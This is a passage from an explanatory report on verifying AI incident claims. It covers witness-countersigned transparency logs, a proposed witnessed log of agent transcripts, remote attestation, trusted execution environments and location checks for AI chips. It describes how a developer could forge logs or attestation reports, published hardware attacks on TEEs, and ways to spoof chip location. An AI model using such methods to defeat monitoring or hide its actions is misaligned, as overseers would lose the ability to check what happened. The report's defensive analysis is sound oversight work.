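
as *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) sets out. If *p* were 0.1 percent, an attack with 1,000 rogue certificates would have a 63 percent chance of detection, but one with a single certificate would have a 0.1 percent chance. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a false log prepared for one investigator.

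### Witness countersigning

Witnesses compare top hashes before anyone relies on them. The operator sends each new top hash to a group of witnesses, with a consistency proof. Each witness looks up the last top hash it signed for that log, checks that the new tree extends it, and countersigns. A reader accepts a top hash only if it has enough countersignatures. The reader can check these without contacting anyone or revealing which entry is being looked up. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses, witnesses do not check whether the entries are true or legitimate.

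Suppose readers require signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. An operator with two conflicting views needs *k* signatures for each, or 2*k* in total. Since there are only *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both, which an honest witness never does. A higher *k* therefore makes a split view harder, but it also lets fewer witnesses block the log, because *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop it. With nine witnesses, the options include:

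| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from six of nine witnesses is a reasonable compromise. The calculation counts a witness as dishonest if it restores an old backup and loses its record of what it last signed, even if this happens by accident. It also assumes that all readers use the same list of nine. If the journalist and the regulator trust different witnesses, their lists may overlap too little for the guarantee to hold.

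Software can also count signatures wrongly. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a program that checks records against transparency logs. Users could require confirmation from several logs, but the program counted entries or validation paths instead of distinct logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement by itself. Version 1.1.5 fixes this.

People can also overcount witnesses when one organisation stands behind several of them. Custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers built to act as witnesses and protect their signing keys. Their hardware and software designs are open, and a public log records their software updates. But Transparency.dev acknowledges that a single team, Google's TrustFabric, stakes its reputation on all of them, so someone worried about TrustFabric itself should count the 15 as one witness.

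A dishonest witness is harder to catch than a dishonest log operator, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed. In April 2025, Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* described a prototype that runs a witness in Google's cloud and lets only an approved program use the signing key. Outsiders can inspect that program and the records of who had access to the key. They have to trust Google and the chip maker AMD instead of the person running the witness.

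Few witnesses are ready for serious use. IPng Networks, an independent operator, provides testing and staging witnesses as a courtesy. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed Google's production witness as still in preparation.

### Two designs for the next generation

In CTng, the monitors that already download the logs would also sign the top hashes. The design needs at least 2*f* + 1 monitors, of which up to *f* may be dishonest, and *f* + 1 must sign. Kong and colleagues' prototype ran 32 monitors with *f* = 8, so nine signatures are enough. With a threshold this low, two separate groups of nine honest monitors could endorse conflicting views, so CTng makes each monitor forward the top hash to the others and wait before signing. Honest monitors should then see any conflict before they sign, and can publish proof of it. This protection depends on messages between honest monitors arriving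 within a known time, so an attacker who could delay them might defeat it. The advantage of the low threshold is that 24 monitors would have to refuse to sign to stop the log.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the other design, in which each authority keeps its own log. The authority first adds an entry, then sends the log's new state to outside cosigners, who check that the log has only grown. The certificate itself consists of the entry, an inclusion proof and the cosigners' signatures, so browsers would never accept one without proof that the authority had logged it. Haber and Stornetta wanted the same property in their telephone switch, which could not act without leaving a record.

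Part of the motive is to reduce the data sent in each connection. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, two timestamps and the authority's signature would add 7,260 bytes. Browsers that already have recent hashes from the log could accept a certificate with an inclusion proof and no signatures.

### A witnessed log of AI incident records

An AI developer could copy the arrangement in Merkle Tree Certificates, keeping its own log while outsiders countersign it:

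1. At the end of each agent run, the developer makes a commitment to the transcript. It commits to long runs in stages.
2. Every hour it adds the new commitments to a Merkle tree, signs the top hash and sends it to nine witnesses, even if nothing has happened. A missing hour is then visible.
3. It publishes the top hash with at least six countersignatures. It also submits the same commitments to a second log that somebody else runs, in case the first one fails.
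4. In a dispute, it gives an investigator the transcript, the random string used in the commitment and an inclusion proof.

The witnesses would see only hashes and log sizes, so the developer would not have to trust them with secrets. A 32-byte top hash with seven 64-byte signatures takes 480 bytes, so a year of hourly publication would take about 4.2 megabytes. Existing witness software accepts almost any kind of log, so cost and engineering are not the main obstacles.

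Keeping the contents private creates a weakness that web certificate logs do not have. A developer could commit to two accounts of run 88, one with an outbound transfer and one without, and later open whichever suited it, whereas in a public log everyone would see both. To prevent the developer from choosing between accounts, each run needs a single numbered place in the log, and an investigator must be able to open every entry from the relevant hours, including those the developer did not select. Competitors could also infer from the log's size how busy the developer was. The developer could hide this by adding blank entries, which it could not fill in later because each commitment is already fixed.

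Existing proposals address related problems. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, keeps signed top hashes but rejects a single public log, partly because conversations are private and having all users audit them together is impractical. It also notes that conversations are not append-only, and that two incompatible versions need not be a sign of cheating. Committing to a whole run as one entry avoids the problem of incompatible versions, because any branches stay inside the transcript. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes evidence bundles for messages between different organisations' agents, with inclusion proofs and witness checks that can be verified offline later. Sello, described earlier, would put services' receipts in a public log. None of these is a witnessed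 log of a developer's incident records, and no developer appears to have piloted one.

### Who would refuse, and who would watch

Browsers enforce certificate logging by rejecting certificates that are not properly logged. In December 2025, agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reported that 16 authorities had made logging mistakes within a week, so that some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates. In the discussion that followed Ayer (2025), in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, participants agreed that no browser maker's rules for authorities required logging. But customers complained that their certificates did not work, and one authority, SHECA, announced a fix the day after Ayer named it. A formal requirement came later, and DigiCert (2026) cites Chrome's rules as its reason for logging all public certificates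 from June 2026.

Browsers can enforce certificate logging because a certificate they reject is useless. Model weights, even stolen ones, run just as well without a log entry, so enforcement would have to deny the developer something else it wants. Online services could turn away agents whose runs are not logged, and cloud providers could require logging from anyone who rents their chips. Large customers, government buyers and insurers could write the requirement into contracts. Courts and journalists could give little weight to a transcript that a developer produces after an accusation if it had made no earlier commitment to that transcript. These measures would mainly affect developers that want to sell or to be believed, and would not stop a thief who already has the weights.

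Apple has the closest existing equivalent to browser enforcement. Unmitigated Risk (2026) notes that Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its cloud AI service, to a transparency log, and that users' devices restrict which servers they communicate with. But Apple controls both the devices and the servers, and the log covers software releases, not what happens when the software runs.

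The second missing part is an owner with a reason to watch the log. The owner of example.org can spot a rogue certificate because it knows which ones it ordered. A business that hires an AI agent could similarly recognise a run it never requested, if the developer let it see the entries for its own account. For model weights, the only owner is the developer, whose word is in dispute, so somebody else would have to be paid to look, such as an auditor, an insurer or a government AI safety institute. Chrome's security engineers take turns watching the web's logs and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Random sampling cannot replace a specific complaint, because an auditor who samples 1 percent of runs has a 1 percent chance of finding the single run that went wrong.

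Witnesses would be easier to recruit, since the work is light and exposes no secrets. Universities, news organisations, rival developers and public bodies in several countries could do it, though one government might be able to compel several of them. Someone also has to decide whose signatures count. On the web, Google largely does this. Mozilla accepts the logs on Chrome's list and tells new operators to apply through Google. No one does this for AI. If a developer could choose its nine witnesses, it would need only three willing to sign a second version of the log.

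## Remote attestation of hardware and software

Witnesses can stop a developer from rewriting a log entry, but they cannot tell whether the program that wrote it was working properly. The entry "02:14, run 88, no outbound transfer" is only as reliable as the monitoring software that produced it, which the developer chose and installed. Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence of which software was used.

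### One attestation from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard terms. The attester is the machine being checked, and the data it produces about itself is the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. It passes the result to a relying party, who uses it to make a decision. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to produce truthful evidence.

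Suppose an investigator, the relying party, wants to know what is running on a developer's logging server:

1. In the factory, the chip maker gives the chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before running it. This hash is the bootloader's measurement.
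3. The bootloader measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system measures the logging program. The chip adds each measurement to a protected register.
4. The investigator sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the register's value and the nonce. (In many designs the factory key certifies a second key, which does the signing.)
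6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the register with the reference value.

The chip updates the register by the rule

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

If the register starts at zero and the three measurements are *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, it ends at

*R*₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃)

The register works like the hash chain described earlier, except that software on the server cannot set it to a value of its choice. Until the next restart, the software can only add measurements, whereas the operator of an ordinary log can recalculate the whole chain.

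If the developer installs a logging program that leaves out transfers, its measurement will differ from *m*₃, so the register will not end at *R*₃ and the verifier will reject the report. Once the program is running, it cannot bring the register to *R*₃, because it would have to find an input that hashes to that value. A dishonest operating system could supply a false measurement of the logging program, but the bootloader would already have measured the operating system. Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first, so the verifier has to trust the endorser about it, which is why engineers call that code a root of trust.

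Without the nonce, the developer could save an accurate report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send Monday's report on Wednesday. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the investigator asked for it. For the same reason, a report obtained today is poor evidence about last month, since the developer may have restarted the server with different software in between. To support the 02:14 entry, the server would have had to attest around 02:14, using a nonce that the developer could not have predicted, such as the latest top hash from a log run by an unrelated party.

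### What a valid report establishes

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes attestation as demonstrating that software "has been properly instantiated on a platform". A valid report shows that a genuine chip of a specific type loaded software with specific hashes, and that the chip produced the report after receiving the nonce.

Remote attestation does not show that the software was good. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a hash becomes meaningful only when customers can tie it to something real, such as an audit. The group favours publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it, but admits that publication does not guarantee that anyone will.

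An attestation report does not show what the software did after the chip measured it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this point about credentials that rest on attestation, which prove that a trusted process is running but guarantee nothing about its next action. This limitation is especially serious for AI because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. A hash of the weights identifies a model exactly but reveals almost nothing about how it behaved in a particular run. An attacker may also change the software after it has been measured by exploiting a bug while it is running.

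Attestation measurements cover only the parts of a system that someone chose to include. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review on an Ethereum research forum, Google's cloud passes some hardware configuration data to protected machines without publishing signed reference values for it. Researchers have shown that attackers can use malicious data of this kind to take control of such a machine.

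A report also covers only one machine. A developer could attest one server and move the weights through another. Supporting a claim that nothing happened therefore requires reports from every machine that could have taken part, plus a trustworthy list of those machines. The chip location checks described in the next section could help with that list.

A failed attestation does not prove wrongdoing. The Trusted Computing Group warns that faulty components and connections can cause failures, and that one bad signal can lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions. As with a gap in a log, an investigator would first need to know how often machines that have not been tampered with fail attestation.

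### Trusted execution environments and GPUs

Measured boot does little to stop an owner from altering the server's memory after startup. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts part of the memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system the owner controls, from accessing it. Earlier versions protected a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares the physical one with others. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents and includes the result in its report.

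Large models mostly run on GPUs, which have their own memory outside this protection. Nvidia's H100 therefore has a confidential computing mode and its own attestation, which covers the GPU's identity, firmware version and ability to run in that mode. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.

The two reports need to be tied together, or an operator could present a genuine GPU report from another computer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this in Omega, a system that runs many AI agents inside one protected virtual machine. When a user sends a nonce, the processor signs a report containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a newly generated public key. The user then encrypts requests with a key derived from that public key, so only the attested machine can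 read them.

### Attesting the software that keeps the log

Remote attestation can help keep a log's signing key from the developer that operates the log. The recording program runs in a trusted execution environment, generates its signing key there and puts a hash of the public key in its attestation report. An investigator who has read the program's code and recognises its measurement in the report knows that only this program can sign with that key. If the code has no function for revising entries, the developer cannot get a signature on an altered entry, even though it owns the server. Transparency.dev's prototype witness protects its key in a similar way.

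The developer could still restore a saved copy of the recorder from before 02:14 and have it write a different history. Omega exposes this by numbering its stored entries with a counter that cannot go backwards, and witnesses who kept a copy of the later top hash would expose it too. The developer could also feed the recorder false data. If the recorder gets its network traffic data from a device outside the protected area, the developer can tamper with that device, and the recorder will sign a false entry.

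Omega reduces this risk by placing the agent and the recorder inside the same boundary. Its agents have no direct network access. Every call to an outside tool or another agent goes through the platform, which checks the call against a policy and logs the call and the decision. In principle, an agent cannot act on the outside world without leaving a record, as with Haber and Stornetta's telephone switch.

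*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this field, describes another design, BlockA2A, that divides the work in the same way. Attestation establishes which code is running, and a blockchain records what it did. Each is weak evidence without the other, because an unattested recorder could write anything and attestation alone leaves no record of what the agent did.

Bodea and colleagues measured Omega on a server with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, though the system can store and reuse many of these results. Attesting a request and its answer added about 0.2 seconds. The GPU's protected mode reduced throughput by less than 3 percent. Excluding the time for attestation measurements, a typical step in an agent's task took 7 percent longer on Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent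 longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation.

The speeds are encouraging, but the prototype lacked the hardware barrier that would keep agents away from the recorder, and the tests ran without the measured boot sequence. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03 percent to running time. They also used an automated prover to show that a user who verifies a report can trust that a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's own attestations work, and the system does not defend against physical attacks.

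### Attesting a safety test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to the results of a model's safety evaluation. A developer may not want to hand over its weights, and an auditor may not want the developer to see the test questions. Each therefore encrypts its material and sends it to a trusted execution environment, which runs the tests. The environment publishes a signed statement linking hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. A user who later sends the model a prompt receives a similar statement linking the model, the prompt, the response and the score.

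Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit. The statement would not show whether the model drove well that day. In a disputed AI incident, the link between prompt and response may be more useful than the audit score, because a developer could not later edit either one in a transcript without creating a detectable mismatch.

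Their prototype used ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for a GPU without protection. The cost per 100,000 tokens was:

| Set-up | Cost |
|---|---|
| Processor with protection | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores without protection | $2.61 |
| GPU without protection | $0.12 |

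The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 21.7 times relative to a GPU, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. The protected version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the increase comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using protected GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. Omega's small loss of throughput suggests it could be lower still. Compression also affected the results. The protected model, which was compressed, scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent. An auditor would have to decide whether a score for the compressed model is adequate evidence about the model that customers use.

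### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already combines attestation with a public software log in Private Cloud Compute, the cloud AI service mentioned earlier. Each server attests to its software, and a user's device sends data only if the log lists that software. Willison (2024), a software developer, called this the most impressive part of the design. Users' devices would not send data to a server running a secret build, so Apple would have to publish the build, and researchers could then examine it. The log would be much less useful without attestation, because nobody could tell whether the servers were running the published software.

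Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out privileged access to running servers, even for staff dealing with a serious outage, and any mechanism for loading extra software that would widen access. In assessing a claimed incident, this would be useful evidence that nobody at the company altered a server while it was running.

However, Trail of Bits, a security firm, warned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because Apple effectively owns the keys. In RFC 9334's terms, Apple is the endorser, supplies the reference values, and wrote the verifier on the user's phone. Attestation protects users much better against an intruder or a rogue employee than against a decision by Apple.

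The service is also designed to keep requests private, so even its error logs must not compromise that privacy. An AI developer that copied the design exactly could prove which software handled a request but still have no transcript to show an investigator.

### When the suspect owns the machine

People with physical access to a server have defeated these protections cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that the equipment for such an attack, which earlier research had priced at about $170,000, could cost a hobbyist less than $1,000. KU Leuven announced a separate attack, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with colleagues in Britain. ETH Zurich's Fabricked attack did not need physical access, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

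| Attack | Cost and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000, physical access, under 45 minutes | Forged reports for Intel's SGX, an older type of protected environment |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50, physical access | Extracted sensitive data from protected servers; affects Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000, physical access, about 15 minutes | Forged Intel SGX and TDX reports at the highest trust level; passed Nvidia's attestation with unprotected workloads; extracted signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |
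| Fabricked (April 2026) | No physical access, but control of the server's firmware | Forged AMD SEV-SNP reports; read and altered protected memory |

Intel and AMD do not regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD responds similarly to a report from members of the Battering RAM team. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update cannot correct the memory encryption in existing processors.

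Intel and AMD have released partial remedies. In November 2025, Intel updated its list of revoked keys so that forged reports from the researchers' public demonstration would fail, although a verifier using an old copy of the list would still accept them. Revocation works only for keys that Intel knows about. AMD announced fixes for a different physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered the attack out of scope. It also patched Fabricked on three generations of processors, including the one in Omega's test server. The researchers had told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, so for about eight months verifiers accepted reports without knowing of a flaw that could have produced false ones.

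Intel and AMD assume that whoever runs the server protects the building. This is often reasonable for a company renting space from a large cloud provider, because an attacker would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, probably with help from several people, any of whom might reveal the attack. In a dispute about an AI incident, though, the developer may own the building and employ the guards. If the developer extracted a signing key, it could write any log it wanted and attach a valid attestation that the approved recorder had produced it.

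Witnesses limit what such a developer can do. If it published the log's top hash and the attestation report at 03:00, it cannot forge an account at noon that matches them. It would have had to prepare the forgery before 03:00, which is much harder if it did not expect the incident. A developer that planned the incident, or knew it would want to hide certain transfers, would have had time to prepare the forgery.

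Renting the hardware also helps, because the developer would then need the cloud provider's cooperation or an insider there. But an Intel report does not normally show whose building the machine is in. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), proposes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, which a verifier could check alongside the attestation. A statement naming a large cloud provider would reassure someone who trusts that provider, but one naming the developer under suspicion would only confirm that the developer had the machine.

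Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro system, for which Amazon signs the attestation, so anyone relying on that attestation has to trust Amazon. They claim that memory encryption in their design keeps out physical attackers, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Nitro as having no memory encryption and no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. If that is right, the results Schnabl and colleagues published are only as trustworthy as Amazon.

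### Reliance on the chip maker

Even if nobody tampers with the hardware, the verifier depends on the company that made it. Intel certifies the keys in its chips and decides which keys to revoke. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that the company also starts the updates that verifiers check for. Intel runs a verification service too, Intel Trust Authority. An investigator can use a different verifier, but it will still rely on Intel's certificates.

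A chip maker is in much the same position as DigiNotar. Anyone who controls its certifying key can certify a key that was never in a real chip, then use that key to sign reports about machines that do not exist. A public log of chip certificates would be a weaker safeguard than Certificate Transparency, because outsiders do not know how many chips a manufacturer has made and so could not spot an extra certificate.

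A government could exploit this dependence, or put pressure on the cloud provider instead. The Trusted Computing Group concludes that if a state forced a provider to install compromised software, a hash nobody can interpret would give customers no protection. A public software log would at least stop the provider from hiding the compromised version. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a government able to compel both the provider and the chip maker could defeat the protection completely. The paper calls the chip maker's part speculative because it depends on Intel and AMD keeping the secret keys of the chips they sell. A government that only wanted false reports would not need those keys, since the maker could certify a new one.

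There is no public evidence in these disputes that a chip maker has done this, but the possibility affects how much weight a report deserves. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a reader in another country might reasonably discount an attestation that supports the US government's account of an incident and give more weight to one that contradicts it.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This would also suit a recorder, because copies that receive the same input should produce the same log, and one uncompromised copy is enough to reveal a discrepancy. It works less well for the model itself, whose outputs may differ even without tampering. Each extra system that holds the weights also adds a place where they could be stolen, so a developer worried about theft has good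 reason to duplicate only the recorder.

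## Verifying where AI chips are

Someone testing an incident claim may need to know where a machine is, but an attestation report does not normally show this. The most developed method of locating a chip comes from efforts to stop people smuggling AI chips into China. It works by timing how quickly the chip answers a message.

### Turning delay into distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the method in a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. In a version that needs no clock on the chip, a check works like this:

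1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature.
4. It converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most *D* kilometres away, where

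*D* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t*

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. Signing time and network detours add to the delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that.

IAPS worked through two cases using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply in 9.33 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of the landmark and makes a location in China implausible. If a Japanese buyer had secretly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take 48.48 milliseconds, which would only put the chip within 4,848 km. That would be a reason to investigate because the chip could be in China, though it would not prove that it was.

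A slow reply is very weak evidence of distance. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far. At 100 km per millisecond, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could have come from up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that delay doesn't rule out any location.

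Using several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose landmarks A and B are 1,500 km apart, and a chip replies to A in 10 milliseconds and to B in 8. The chip must be within 1,000 km of A and 800 km of B. On a flat map, the circles with those radii overlap in a lens about 300 km wide and 990 km long. A third landmark off to one side could shorten the lens.

Researchers get tighter estimates by first measuring the delays between landmarks, to learn how delay relates to distance in that region. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how Kohls and Diaz then search for the position that best fits all the measurements. These estimates depend on the network behaving normally, but the limit set by the speed of light does not.

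### Can a chip look nearer than it is?

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot send the reply early because the owner does not know the nonce in advance. A decoy computer in Tokyo could receive the nonce quickly, but it would have to forward the nonce to the chip in Shanghai for signing, and the extra distance would measurably delay the reply.

The decoy works if it has the chip's key. Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute as saying that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip and removing it would take highly specialised tools. An unsigned design paper, which builds on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and has the same title, describes a method easier than extracting the key. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's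 main processor does it. If that processor can copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely, it can answer from a different country.

Supporters and researchers disagree about whether an owner can also shorten the delay. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can only lengthen it. IAPS warns that they could lease dark fibre, private optical cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. This can fool a system that has learned to expect slower public routes, although it cannot beat the 100 km rule because light travels no faster in dark fibre. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

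A chip connected by radio or laser could be farther away than the 100 km rule allows, because light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. A cautious verifier could assume that speed instead, but the Tokyo chip's reply time would then allow a distance of up to 1,400 km. That reaches China, so an honest owner would fail the check. IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

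Added delay can also mislead systems that treat a slow reply as evidence of distance. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of going unnoticed. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the position by about 700 km. The simplest defence against added delay is to set a maximum time and treat any later reply as unconfirmed.

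### Tests and working systems

IAPS put the accuracy of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the landmarks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites accuracy to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Those results come from research on locating ordinary machines on the internet.

There is less evidence from AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a "rudimentary version" of location verification has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier might not need to build its own network. Neither account gives an accuracy figure.

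Nvidia has also built its own location verification tool. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an update that customers could choose to install and that could indicate which country a chip was in. The tool uses the GPU's confidential computing features and times messages to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia presents the product, called Fleet Intelligence, as a way for data centres to monitor their equipment. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres, though Google did not comment.

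The alternatives to timing have different weaknesses:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check | Cheap to repeat, with no visit | Works only when the chip is switched on and networked |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors can find hardware that nobody declared | Expensive, and the owner can stage what they see |
| Live video | Cheaper than a visit | The owner could substitute AI-generated video |
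| Recalling random chips at 24 to 48 hours' notice | Inspectors get the chip itself | The owner may send a replica or swap serial numbers |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions | Signals often fail inside data centres, and researchers faked them for about $200 |

Staged inspections are a concern. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers, after shipping the real servers to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. A signed reply to a nonce would be even harder to fake with a replica.

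In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discussed his team's comparison of these methods with Tavenner. The team judged that only physical inspections and delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Delay checks cannot follow chips in transit, however. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

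### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. The mechanism could be a delay check, a periodic on-site audit, a statement from a trusted company that it still controls its chips, or something else the department finds convincing. The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, location-based shutdowns or hardware changes, and its rules do not apply to chips inside the United States. It also lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

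The amendment had not become law by early December. In November, senators were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for their own defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Four days later, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to act.

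The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

Nvidia objects publicly on grounds of trust, saying that its chips should contain no backdoors (hidden ways in), kill switches or spyware. It also worries about losing overseas customers. The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency had already asked Nvidia whether its products give the United States hidden access, and that Nvidia denies they do. Transformer suggested that the proposed tracking law had added to Chinese concerns.

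CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a delay check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, could not switch it off, and would reveal nothing about the work it was doing. That is a good answer to the charge that the check would spy on computations. The group's assurance that companies would keep location data to themselves unless there was a problem is weaker, because Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department keep its own record.

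Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

### What location adds to an incident claim

A delay check can test whether registered chips are where their owner says they are. This would help an investigator who has attestation reports from a list of machines and wants to confirm their location.

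The chip's signature does not prove how long the reply took, because only the landmark measures the time. A dishonest landmark operator could record 2 milliseconds instead of 40, and the log entry would be false from the start. With Nvidia's software, the investigator would be trusting Nvidia for both the chip's key and the timing. Timings from landmarks run by unrelated organisations would be more convincing, especially if each landmark sent its results to a witnessed log immediately. Those stored results would matter in a dispute because a location check, like an attestation report, covers only the moment it was made.

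Suppose a newspaper reports that a stolen copy of a model is running in a named data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The data centre's owner says the building holds 4,000 registered chips and that a bank rents all of them. A landmark in Singapore sends the chips a challenge, and they reply within 2 milliseconds, so they are within 200 km of the landmark. That area includes Johor, but also all of Singapore and some Indonesian islands. A landmark inside the building would give a tighter limit.

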